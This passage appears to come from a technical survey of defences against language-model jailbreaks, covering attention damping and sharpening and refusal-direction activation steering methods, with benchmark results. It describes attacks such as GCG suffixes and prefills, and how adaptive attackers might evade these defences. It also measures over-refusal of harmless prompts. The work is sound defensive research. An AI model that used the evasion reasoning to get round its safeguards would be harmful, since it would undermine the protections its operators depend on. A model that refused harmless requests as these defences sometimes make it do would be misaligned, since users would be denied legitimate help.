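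The starting rate of 60% depends on how the researchers mixed the prompts, so it is little evidence of how often GCG succeeds in general. The relative reductions are more useful, although they could also change with a different mix of strong and weak suffixes. With the defence, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 was still about two fifths of what it had been. A reduction of that size would not stop an attacker who can try many suffixes on the same request.

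It is also unclear how many of the failed attacks ended in a clean refusal. An attack would count as failed even if the answer only became vaguer and dropped into the researchers' borderline range on StrongREJECT. A vague answer is better than a detailed one for preventing harm, but it doesn't mean the model's refusal has been restored.

### The cost for ordinary prompts

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the damping lowered scores on two standard benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the answers with those of a reference model, so the score is more sensitive to the quality of the writing. The losses were small on both benchmarks. The paper's text reports at most 2%, although Gemma 2 lost 2.2 points on AlpacaEval.

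One possible reason that damping lowers benchmark scores so little is that attention sinks in ordinary text often carry little information. If much of the top 1% in a harmless prompt consists of punctuation and similar tokens, the model can do without most of it. But some harmless prompts depend on a few words near the end, such as an instruction to answer in French or to return only a number. Information from those words has to reach the template tokens, so they may attract high attention scores. An average over a broad benchmark could hide a loss on such prompts, and neither MMLU nor AlpacaEval measures over-refusal.

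### Sharpening attention instead of damping it

Hu and colleagues propose a defence that changes attention in nearly the opposite way. Their method, Attention Sharpening, divides the comparison between query and key by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the model calculates the attention scores. For an answer token $k$ and a prompt of $n$ tokens, the new scores are

$$a'_{ki} = \left(\sum_{m=1}^{n} a_{km}\right)\frac{\exp\left(q_k \cdot k_i/(T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(q_k \cdot k_j/(T\sqrt{d})\right)}.$$

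The factor in front keeps the total attention on the prompt unchanged, while the fraction shifts more of it to the tokens that already had the highest scores. With $T = 0.5$ and two tokens, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.

Sharpening restores some of the request's lost attention if the request has the larger score, but reduces it further if the suffix does. In the second case, a request token with 0.3 against a suffix token with 0.7 would fall to 0.16. Hu and colleagues argue that this still defeats the attack, because the model then attends too little to the harmful request to give an answer that is useful to the attacker. Since they also found that GCG leaves the request with much less attention than usual, this second effect may account for much of the defence's success, though it would make the answers useless without making the model refuse.

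Hu and colleagues compared Attention Sharpening with two older defences that alter the prompt, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM. They tested all three on prompts for 100 AdvBench requests, using only prompts that had already succeeded with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR or the attack based on invented conversations. Attention Sharpening did about as well as Token Highlighter and significantly better than SmoothLLM, while maintaining performance on AlpacaEval. They report that it adds no computing time or memory. Against GCG, stronger settings of the two older defences lowered attack success and raised the attention rate, which suggests that these defences work partly by undoing attention capture.

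Hijacking suppression shrinks the largest contributions to the template tokens, while sharpening enlarges the largest scores for the prompt. Since both methods help, a simple explanation of either is hard to give. They act at different points and may both work for the reasons given, but a GCG suffix might also be so finely tuned to one pattern of attention that many kinds of disturbance would break it. In that case, a suffix tuned to the disturbed model might work again.

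### Whether anyone has tested an adaptive attack

Ben-Tov and colleagues made their test suffixes against undefended models. They report no adaptive attack on hijacking suppression, and no one else appears to have published a test since. The 9 to 24% success rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the defence.

An adaptive test would be easy to set up because the rule is fixed and has only two settings. An evaluator with white-box access could run the same search with suppression on and compare success rates for equal compute. The knockout gives some reason to expect that the attack would become harder, since GCG suffixes depend on the path that the defence weakens. But suppression only weakens part of that path, and the knockout used suffixes optimised with the path intact, so a search run against the defence might find suffixes that work another way.

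## Adding a refusal direction at a fixed strength

Another defence adds the missing refusal signal back to the activations. It is more direct than hijacking suppression, which weakens the suffix's effect and relies on the model's training to produce the refusal.

The technique comes from research on controlling models in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used activations to understand and control properties such as honesty and harmlessness. Rimsky and others then developed contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference in activations between contrasting prompts and adds the result to the residual stream. That work already steered models along a refusal direction, as O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) note in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. To defend a model this way, an operator adds the refusal direction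 on every prompt, including those that aren't attacks.

### The update and its three settings

For an activation $h$ (written $x$ in earlier formulas) and a refusal direction $\hat r$ of length 1, the update is

$$h' = h + \lambda \hat r, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad h' \cdot \hat r = h \cdot \hat r + \lambda.$$

The fixed update raises each activation's projection onto the refusal direction by exactly $\lambda$ and leaves the components orthogonal to it unchanged. A prompt that starts with a higher projection therefore also ends with a higher one, whereas the reset that Yu and colleagues used moves every activation to the same level.

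The defender has to choose a layer, the tokens whose activations to change, and the strength $\lambda$. In very early layers, the model has not yet separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and a change in the last layers comes too late to affect much of the computation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier steering studies in preferring the middle layers, and steers at layers 14 to 20 of four models.

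Which tokens are steered affects how many harmless requests the model refuses. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied a different attack, the prefill, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, adding a harm direction at every token made the model refuse 58% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. Adding it only at the answer's tokens lowered these rates to 48% and 12%. Kwon's explanation is that steering the prompt's tokens makes a harmless request register as harmful.

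The same strength can have different effects in different models, because their activations differ in size. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the strengths at which each model's answers turned incoherent, and found an upper limit of 0.6 for Llama 3 8B and 16 for Gemma 2 9B. The strength therefore has to be set separately for each model.

### Why one strength causes over-refusal

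In the toy example, adding 1.5 raises the attacked request's projection from 0.3 to 1.8, but it also raises a harmless prompt's projection from 0.1 to 1.6. If the model refuses whenever the projection is above 1, it now refuses both.

A smaller strength can help. The table adds a third prompt, which is harmless but sounds harmful, such as the XSTest question "How can I kill a Python process?"

| Invented prompt | No steering | $\lambda = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ |
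|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with suffix | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary harmless prompt | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Harmless prompt that sounds harmful | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

At a strength of 0.8, the model refuses the attacked request and answers the ordinary prompt. Any strength between 0.7 and 0.9 would do this, which leaves little room for error. Any strength that makes the model refuse the attacked request also makes it refuse the third prompt, because the third prompt has a higher projection. Steering at strength $\lambda$ is equivalent to lowering the threshold for refusal from 1 to $1-\lambda$, so it cannot separate a harmless prompt from a harmful one with a lower projection.

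A fixed strength works better in real models than in this example, because later layers respond to the whole activation and not just one coordinate. GCG suffixes often leave the harm signal in place, so a model may need less steering to refuse an attacked request than a harmless one, though the size of this difference has to be measured.

### Jailbreak Antidote

Shen and colleagues built the most widely tested defence of this kind. They collect the last-token activations of harmful and harmless prompts, with no attack prompts among them, and find a direction by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. At each layer, with $H$ the set of activations and $\bar h$ their average, they compute the covariance matrix

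$$C = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}(h-\bar h)(h-\bar h)^{\top}$$

and take its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $d$, as the "safety direction".

Unlike the difference in means, this calculation does not use information about which prompts are harmful, so it recovers a refusal direction only if the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is the largest source of variation. Because $d$ and $-d$ are equally good eigenvectors, the defender must also check which one leads to refusal.

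A few of the numbers in $d$ are much larger than the rest. The researchers keep the 5% with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. For an activation of 2,560 numbers, that leaves 128. With $m$ as a mask of ones and zeros that marks the chosen positions, the update is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(d \odot m),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number and $\alpha$ plays the part of $\lambda$. The defence applies this at selected layers, only at the last token of the prompt. Preparation took under a minute for models of up to 8 billion parameters and about five and a half minutes for one of 72 billion. Answering takes about as long as before.

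Shen and colleagues report that keeping only 5% of the vector's numbers balanced safety and usefulness about as well as the full vector, while keeping 0.5% gave little protection. They also found that at high strengths the full vector hurt ordinary answers far more than the 5% version. Part of this difference probably arises simply because removing 95% of the numbers shortens the vector, which weakens the push at any given $\alpha$. The results support the claim that a small part of the direction is enough, but they are weaker evidence that leaving out the rest protects ordinary answers.

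The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and ten attacks on nine models. Five attacks were popular role-play templates, and two reworded the request in the past or future tense. The others were PAIR, GCG and a random search for working prompts. The table shows attack success rates, converted from the paper's defence success rates and averaged over the attacks. The last column is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the defended model won against the undefended version, so 50% means no change.

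| Model | ASR undefended | ASR defended | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.8% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 46.8% | 20.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 70.8% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 44.7% | 4.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.1% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 22.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.5% | 21.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6% | 0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 37.3% | 6.1% | 52.8% |

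The rows for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.5 7B are identical, probably because of a copying error, so these figures may cover only eight models. The researchers suggest that larger models gain more because they encode more information about safety. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the defence nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama 3 8B but left 22% on Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size.

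These rates are also lower than they would be under a looser definition of a jailbreak. A Llama 3 70B judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak, so even an answer rated 9 counted as a successful defence.

The averages are weak evidence about suffixes because GCG is only one of the ten attacks. The researchers also tested every model with attack prompts that had succeeded in earlier studies, but a suffix found on one model often fails on another even without a defence. On Llama 3 70B, none of the attacks, including GCG, succeeded against the defence.

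In a second, more informative test, Shen and colleagues fixed the defence's settings and let GCG search for new prompts against the defended model. The defence cut GCG's success rate from 54% to 17% on Llama 2 7B, from 30% to 14% on Llama 2 13B, and from 27% to 7% on Llama 3 8B. Steering therefore still helps when the attacker searches against the defended model, but on Llama 3 8B the remaining 7% is well above the 0.6% average for reused prompts.

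The harm to ordinary users looks small in the table, and on Llama 3 8B the scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, did not fall. But none of these benchmarks focuses on harmless prompts that sound harmful, which are the most likely to be wrongly refused. Llama 3 8B and 70B also refused more of AlpacaEval's ordinary prompts as $\alpha$ increased.

One of their examples resembles the toy table. The harmful request, which the attack reworded as a question about the past, was for an anonymous letter attacking a colleague's biracial marriage. The harmless request was for a letter celebrating the marriage. Without steering, the model complied with the attack. At a strength of 0.28, it refused the attack and still wrote the celebratory letter, but at 0.51 it refused both requests.

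### Refusal Activation Steering

In a smaller study, the AAAI student abstract *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) use the difference in means. They recorded activations in Llama 3.1 8B at the first token of the answer for about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. They chose layer 20, where the two groups were furthest apart relative to their spread, and added the vector during the first few steps of the answer. The abstract's formula subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one. That vector would point away from refusal in the convention used here, so anyone reproducing the method should check the sign.

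The refusal rate rose by about 52% in relative terms, from 41.3% to 62.8%. Attack success fell by about 40% in relative terms, from 51.9% to 31.3%, so nearly a third of the prompts still drew a harmful answer.

Over-refusal rose only from 5.2% to 7.1%, but with 210 harmless prompts, that is a difference of about four refusals. The test set, WildJailbreak, consists of readable prompts that disguise a request, for example as fiction or research. The study therefore adds evidence that a fixed vector can increase refusal, but it does not test the defence against suffixes.

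### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A difference in means may mix refusal with incidental differences between the two groups of prompts. Sparse autoencoders might fix this, because they let a defender steer with only the features that concern refusal.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this on Phi-3 Mini with an autoencoder of 24,576 features. They ran the model on a single harmful request, which it refused, and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then tested candidates on 250 prompts and chose the one that raised refusals most reliably. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they clamped the feature, which means setting its value to a constant $c$ at every token. If its current value is $z$ and its vector is $d$, this amounts to

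$$h' = h + (c - z)\,d.$$

Most features have $z = 0$ on most tokens, so clamping is close to adding a fixed vector. The table shows how clamping affects refusals on WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. It also shows the effect on two tests of ability, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Clamp value | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
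| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model much safer but much less useful. Its test scores fell because it made more mistakes, not because it refused to answer. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions the steered model picked option C far more than any other. Clamping an unrelated philosophy feature could do even more damage, so the loss seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. The trade-off was milder in Llama 3.1 8B, whose MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

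Assogba and colleagues got better results by choosing features more carefully. Their method, CC-Delta, compares the activations on the words of a harmful request when it stands alone and when a jailbreak template surrounds it. A statistical test picks out the features that change consistently, and the defence shifts those features back by their average change. Because an autoencoder turns features into activations by a linear map $W$ plus a constant, the whole procedure reduces to one fixed vector:

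$$h' = h + \alpha\, W(m \odot \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ holds the average changes and $m$ marks the chosen features. CC-Delta is therefore the same update as before with a better-chosen direction, and the model does not need to run the autoencoder when it answers.

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models with thirteen attacks, and on all four it gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than contrastive activation addition. MMLU scores barely changed even when safety improved a lot. The main loss was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and it grew roughly in line with the gain in safety. Good protection usually took tens or hundreds of features, so clamping a single feature, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was probably too crude. When Assogba and colleagues removed both parts of their selection procedure, the model became safe but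 largely useless.

None of the thirteen attacks was an optimised suffix, and CC-Delta in its present form could not learn from one. A suffix does not change the activations on the words before it, so the comparison the method depends on would give zero for every feature. A vector learned from templates might still help against suffixes, but that would need a separate test.

All these defences steer harmless prompts too. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this by steering only when a classifier detects risk.

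### Restored refusal and the right mechanism

Steering can make a model refuse again without repairing what the attack damaged. In an experiment by Kwon, the prefill attack cut the small Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation from harmful prompts, which returned refusal to 100%. Using the average from harmless prompts instead also restored refusal to 100%, at every layer. That second patch carried no harm signal, so the recovery must have come from disrupting the forced opening.

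Adding only the harm direction to the answer's tokens was a fairer test. It restored refusal for 48% of the harmful requests, while random directions of the same length restored it for 14% on average. The harm direction therefore had an effect of its own, although disturbing the activations in any direction may account for part of the 48%. Individual random directions ranged from 0 to 60%, so comparing against only one could have been misleading.

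These figures come from a small model and concern prefilled answers rather than suffixes. A suffix changes the activations of the template tokens that follow it, whereas a prefill leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. But the same caution applies to GCG suffixes, because many kinds of disturbance might also break them.

There is some evidence that the direction itself matters in Jailbreak Antidote. Shen and colleagues found that a negative $\alpha$ made the model less safe than it was without steering, and random disturbance would be unlikely to do this so consistently. They also compared the direction's largest components with randomly chosen ones, but this tests the choice of components, not the direction. Neither they nor Borah and colleagues report results for a random vector of the same length, a control that would show how much of the fall in attack success is due to restoring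 the refusal signal.

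## Steering that depends on the prompt

A fixed push towards refusal cannot spare a harmless prompt that starts out closer to refusal than the attacked one, like the question about killing a Python process. But the two prompts may differ in other coordinates, and a defence can use those to set the push. The fixed vector $\lambda \hat r$ then becomes a function of the activation:

$$h' = h + s(h).$$

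Ideally, $s(h)$ is zero for every harmless prompt and a strong push towards refusal for every prompt containing an attack. To approximate this, the defence has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their activations, just as a monitor does. If it misses an attack, the model is as vulnerable as it was without steering, and if it mistakes a harmless prompt for an attack, the user gets a needless refusal.

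### Switching the refusal vector on and off

The simplest choice for $s$ is a switch. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which steers with a refusal vector $v$ and builds the switch from a second direction, a condition vector $c$ that detects harmful prompts.

To find $c$, they took 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, centred these averages, and used principal component analysis to find the direction. To find $v$, they took 100 harmless instructions, added typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the activations on those openings. The refusals and compliant answers follow the same instructions, so $v$ should mostly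 reflect how a refusal begins and carry little information about harm.

The input to the switch is the activation $h$ at one chosen layer. The rule compares $h$ with its own projection onto the condition vector:

$$\text{steer if}\quad \cos\left(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h\right) > \theta, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c\cdot h}{c\cdot c}\,c.$$

If the condition holds, the defence adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at a chosen set of layers and keeps adding it as the model writes its answer. Otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged.

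The projection points along $c$ or $-c$, whichever is closer in direction to $h$. The similarity is therefore $|c \cdot h| / (\lVert c\rVert \lVert h\rVert)$, the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $c$ and $h$. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection, which changes the exact value.

Harmful prompts do not always score higher than harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3 8B, the researchers ran the test at layer 7 and steered when the similarity was below 0.048. One reason may be that they calculated $c$ from centred activations but applied the test to uncentred ones, so the average activation contributes to every score. They therefore searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that together best separated the calibration prompts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses CAST as a baseline and, like the original implementation,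 runs the check only while the model processes the prompt. This saves computing time, but steering stays off if the harm becomes apparent only in the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested the switch on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that were not in the calibration set. The table shows refusal rates without and with CAST for three of their models.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
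|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Safety improved a lot and over-refusal rose only slightly, but the test was easy. The harmful prompts were plain requests with no attack. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that also supplied the calibration set, and few of them are likely to sound harmful.

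An operator can also combine conditions, so that the model refuses any prompt that resembles either hate speech or a request for legal advice. Reversing a condition makes the model refuse prompts that don't match it, which might be used to restrict a medical assistant to questions about health. Each added condition is another test that can misclassify a prompt.

*Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) gives two examples of harmless prompts that were refused under CAST. One was an arithmetic problem about the calories in a bag of chips, refused on the grounds that the food could cause harm. The other was a question about how to steal the show on stage, which Phi-4 Mini refused to answer.

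Luo and colleagues blame the residual stream, which mixes contributions from all earlier layers and from other tokens. They keep the on/off switch but use the output of one layer's MLP, the small network that treats each token separately. On their account, an MLP works like a store of knowledge that the current input calls up, so a disguised request should still call up much the same harmful knowledge as a plain one. Their method is called FGAS, for FFN-guided activation steering, because another name for the MLP is a feed-forward network (FFN). It has four steps:

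1. Average the MLP's output over all the tokens in the prompt.
2. Subtract the average for the calibration prompts and reduce the result to 96 principal components, giving a short vector $z$.
3. Compare $z$ with two stored prototypes, the average harmful prompt $\mu_{\text{harm}}$ and the average harmless prompt $\mu_{\text{safe}}$.
4. Add a fixed refusal vector to the residual stream if $\cos(z,\mu_{\text{harm}}) - \cos(z,\mu_{\text{safe}}) \ge \theta$, and otherwise leave the activations alone.

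The two prototypes contain less information than they seem to. Luo and colleagues used 505 harmful and 505 harmless prompts and centred them together, so the two averages must add up to zero. One prototype is the exact opposite of the other, and the rule simplifies to

$$\cos(z,\mu_{\text{harm}}) \ge \theta/2.$$

FGAS therefore applies a threshold along one direction, the difference in means. Its thresholds for the three test models lie between −0.04 and 0.03, so it steers roughly when a prompt falls on the harmful side of the midpoint. In the researchers' own comparisons, MLP outputs worked better than the residual stream, and cosine similarity better than a plain projection onto the harmful direction.

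The five attacks tested disguise requests as code, logical formulas, persuasion or other readable text. The table gives the average attack success rate, converted from defence success rates, and accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Model | ASR undefended | ASR with CAST | ASR with FGAS | GSM8K undefended | GSM8K with CAST | GSM8K with FGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | 33.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
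| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 84.7% | 24.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56.0% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 91.3% | 87.0% | 91.3% |

CAST and FGAS both stopped most attacks, but they differed most clearly in their effects on harmless prompts. CAST removed most of Gemma 3's ability to solve mathematics problems, while FGAS left it almost unchanged.

Luo and colleagues report no GCG result, so there is no direct evidence that FGAS works against optimised suffixes, but a rough estimate suggests that it might. Suppose a request has 15 tokens and its suffix has 20, and the suffix's MLP outputs are as large as the request's but perpendicular to them and to the harmful prototype. Averaging over all 35 tokens would reduce the cosine similarity with the harmful prototype to 60% of its original value, still well above a threshold near zero. The suffix cannot change the MLP outputs on the words before it, so it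 can only dilute or offset them. But an attacker who knew the rule could look for suffix tokens whose outputs point towards the harmless prototype, and a longer suffix would have more weight in the average.

### Fitting the strength to the prompt

A switch gives every flagged prompt the same push, even though some attacks move a prompt much further from refusal than others. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the strength instead. They base it on two patterns that they observed in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B:

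- The rejection law: the further a prompt lies from refusal along the refusal direction, the more steering it takes to make the model refuse.
- The harmfulness law: the further a prompt lies towards the harmless end of a harmfulness direction, the stronger a push towards compliance it needs.

These are empirical regularities in three fairly small models, so "law" is a strong word for them. The harmfulness law is useful for defence because jailbreak prompts are generally closer to the harmful end than harmless prompts are.

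Both directions start from $\mu$, the average activation of harmful requests that the model answered. The refusal direction $d_R$ runs from $\mu$ to the average activation of harmful requests that the model refused. Both groups of requests are harmful, so this contrast should isolate refusal better than a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The harmfulness direction $d_H$ runs from $\mu$ to the average activation of harmless requests that the model answered, so it points towards harmlessness despite its name.

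The input is an activation $h$, from which AdaSteer calculates a position along each direction and then a strength for each:

$$p_R = (h-\mu)\cdot d_R, \qquad \lambda_r = w_r\,p_R + b_r,$$
$$p_H = (h-\mu)\cdot d_H, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c\,p_H + b_c.$$

To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that the model had answered, steered the model at various strengths, and recorded the strength needed to produce a refusal. For the second, they took harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused and recorded the strength needed to make it answer. They describe both fits as logistic regression, but the formulas they print are linear. They then adjusted the fits using a small set of jailbreak prompts that did not overlap with the test prompts.

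The output is $h' = h + \lambda_r v_R + \lambda_c v_H$, which the defence applies at every layer and token. Here $v_R$ is simply $d_R$, but $v_H$ is not $d_H$. The paper's formula multiplies $d_R$ by the dot product $d_R \cdot d_H$, so that

$$h' = h + \left[\lambda_r + \lambda_c\,(d_R\cdot d_H)\right] d_R.$$

AdaSteer uses two directions to decide how far to move an activation, but always moves it along the refusal direction. If $\lambda_c$ is positive, the push toward compliance works only when $d_R\cdot d_H$ is negative.

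An invented case shows how the two strengths interact. Suppose that $d_R\cdot d_H = -1$, $\lambda_r = 1 - 0.5\,p_R$ and $\lambda_c = 0.5\,p_H$.

| Invented prompt | $p_R$ | $p_H$ | $\lambda_r$ | $\lambda_c$ | Net push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly attacked request | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Strongly attacked request | −3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Harmless prompt | −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

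The harmless prompt is as far from refusal as the weakly attacked prompt, but its position along the harmfulness direction cancels the push towards refusal. If $p_H$ were 4, the net push would be −0.5, and the defence would steer the model towards answering.

This may explain why AdaSteer sometimes reduced over-refusal. On two collections of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the share answered rose from 94.4% to 97.9% for Llama and from 86.3% to 92.8% for Gemma, but fell from 95.0% to 91.1% for Qwen. For the same reason, an attack that makes a harmful request look harmless along $d_H$ would weaken the defence, and could even make it push the model towards compliance.

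### A map that leaves harmless activations alone

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, build the protection of harmless prompts into the steering itself. The input is again an activation $h$, and the rule multiplies it by a learned matrix $\Delta$ to produce the push:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

The method aims to make $\Delta h$ close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a fixed refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. For the first aim, it restricts the matrix $\Delta$ to the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. Because $\Delta$ then responds only to those directions, $\Delta h$ is zero for every harmless prompt in the calibration set.

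Two coordinates of the toy example are enough to show the idea. Keep the first, which measures refusal, and the third, which was 1.6 for the attacked request and zero for the average harmless prompt. Suppose the harmless prompts have activations (0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the attacked request has (0.3, 1.6). The harmless activations all lie on the first axis, so their null space is the second axis. The projection matrix $P$ erases the first coordinate and keeps the second. If the attacked request needs a push of 1.5 towards refusal, the matrices are

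$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5/1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta$ by the attacked activation gives (1.5, 0), which moves the request to (1.8, 1.6), on the refusal side of the threshold. Multiplying it by either harmless activation gives (0, 0), so neither harmless prompt moves. The harmless prompt at 0.5 started closer to refusal than the attack did, so any fixed strength large enough to make the model refuse the attack would also make it refuse that prompt.

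The example also shows how the method can fail. A different attack at (0.3, 0.4) would receive a push of only 0.375, too little to produce a refusal. A harmless prompt in an unusual format, at (0.1, 1.2), would receive a push of 1.125 and end up above the refusal threshold of 1. The map protects harmless prompts that resemble the calibration set, and it stops attacks only if they move activations outside the usual range for harmless prompts.

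In a real model, the null space is an approximation. Sheng and colleagues collected more than 14,000 harmless prompts, including mathematics problems, while an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 numbers, so probably no direction is exactly perpendicular to all the harmless activations. The researchers therefore put these activations in the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and calculate the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$. Harmless activations have almost no component along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The researchers treat the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, typically 60% of the total, as the null space and build $P$ from them.

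To make the map produce refusals, they then fit it to 2,000 malicious prompts by regularised least squares. With the malicious activations in the columns of $H_m$ and a copy of $r$ in every column of $R$, they look for the matrix $\tilde\Delta$ that minimises

$$\left\lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \right\rVert^2 + \alpha \left\lVert \tilde\Delta P \right\rVert^2,$$

and set $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$. The first term draws every malicious prompt's push towards $r$, and the second keeps the numbers in the matrix small to limit overfitting. The problem has an exact solution, so no gradient descent is needed.

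The clearest evidence that the constraint works is a comparison with adding the same refusal vector to every prompt. With the constant vector, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 91.2% under AlphaSteer and 92.4% without a defence. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 6.0%, 79.2% and 82.0%.

However, the advantage depends on the comparison. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) presents a rival method that scales the steering separately for each token, and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer's on three models. In its tests, AlphaSteer's losses were especially large on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost none.

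### A local direction from a small network

AlphaSteer applies the same matrix to every activation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering Beyond the Support* that attacks are too varied for one linear map. They train a small network $f$ that maps an activation to a single number, called the activation's potential. Training makes the potential higher for harmful requests that the model refuses than for other prompts.

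The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ is the direction in which the potential rises fastest from $h$. At one token near the end of the prompt, the defence takes 20 small steps uphill:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f\left(h^{(k)}\right).$$

The output is the activation after the last step. The gradient can differ from point to point, so the network defines a steering field that may move the activations of two attacked prompts in different directions.

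A landscape gives a fair picture of what the researchers want. Refused requests lie on high ground and harmless prompts on a level plain, where the gradient is zero and the defence does nothing. Attacked prompts lie on a slope that leads up to refusal. With the paper's weights, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{refused}}[f] + 100\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{jailbroken}}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 + 100\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, \lVert\nabla f\rVert - 1)\right].$$

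The first two terms make the network's output higher for refused requests than for anything else. The third makes the gradient smaller around harmless prompts, and the fourth makes it larger around jailbroken ones. The last penalises gradients longer than 1, which stops the other terms from making them arbitrarily large. It also roughly limits how far steering can move an activation. The researchers chose a different step size for each model, so if no gradient is longer than 1, 20 steps can move an activation by at most 1 in Llama 3 8B, 2 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 4 in Mistral 7B.

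Training needs examples of jailbroken activations, but Chen and colleagues do not collect any jailbreak prompts. They begin with the activation $h_r$ of a harmful request that the model refuses and add a vector to it:

$$h_{\text{simulated}} = h_r + R\,v.$$

To find suitable vectors, the method searches for 512 directions that, when added at one layer, cause large and consistent changes eight layers later. A further term in the search keeps the directions different from one another. Although the search does not optimize for compliance, many of the directions produce it. On average, 148 of the 512 directions jailbroke Llama 3 on a given harmful prompt, compared with 185 for Qwen and 267 for Mistral. An answer counted as a jailbreak if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.5.

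Training then alternates between two steps. One step adjusts the directions so that the simulated activations land where the current gradient is weak and the defence would barely move them. The other updates the network to make the potential steeper there. This is adversarial training with simulated activations instead of actual attack prompts.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the simulated activations resembled real ones. For each of six attacks, they found the ten directions in which its activations varied most. They then measured how much of the 20 best-matching simulated activations lay within those directions. This coverage grew during training, while the average StrongREJECT score fell. Without the adversarial step, coverage stayed low and the defence stopped improving at a worse level. Simulating only activations that make the model open with a phrase such as "sure" also gave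 narrower coverage and weaker protection.

This is reasonable evidence that varied and difficult examples help. It does not show that the simulation covers most attacks, because the measure uses only the closest 20 activations. The researchers treat coverage as a proxy and warn that adding vectors may not reproduce attacks written in ciphers.

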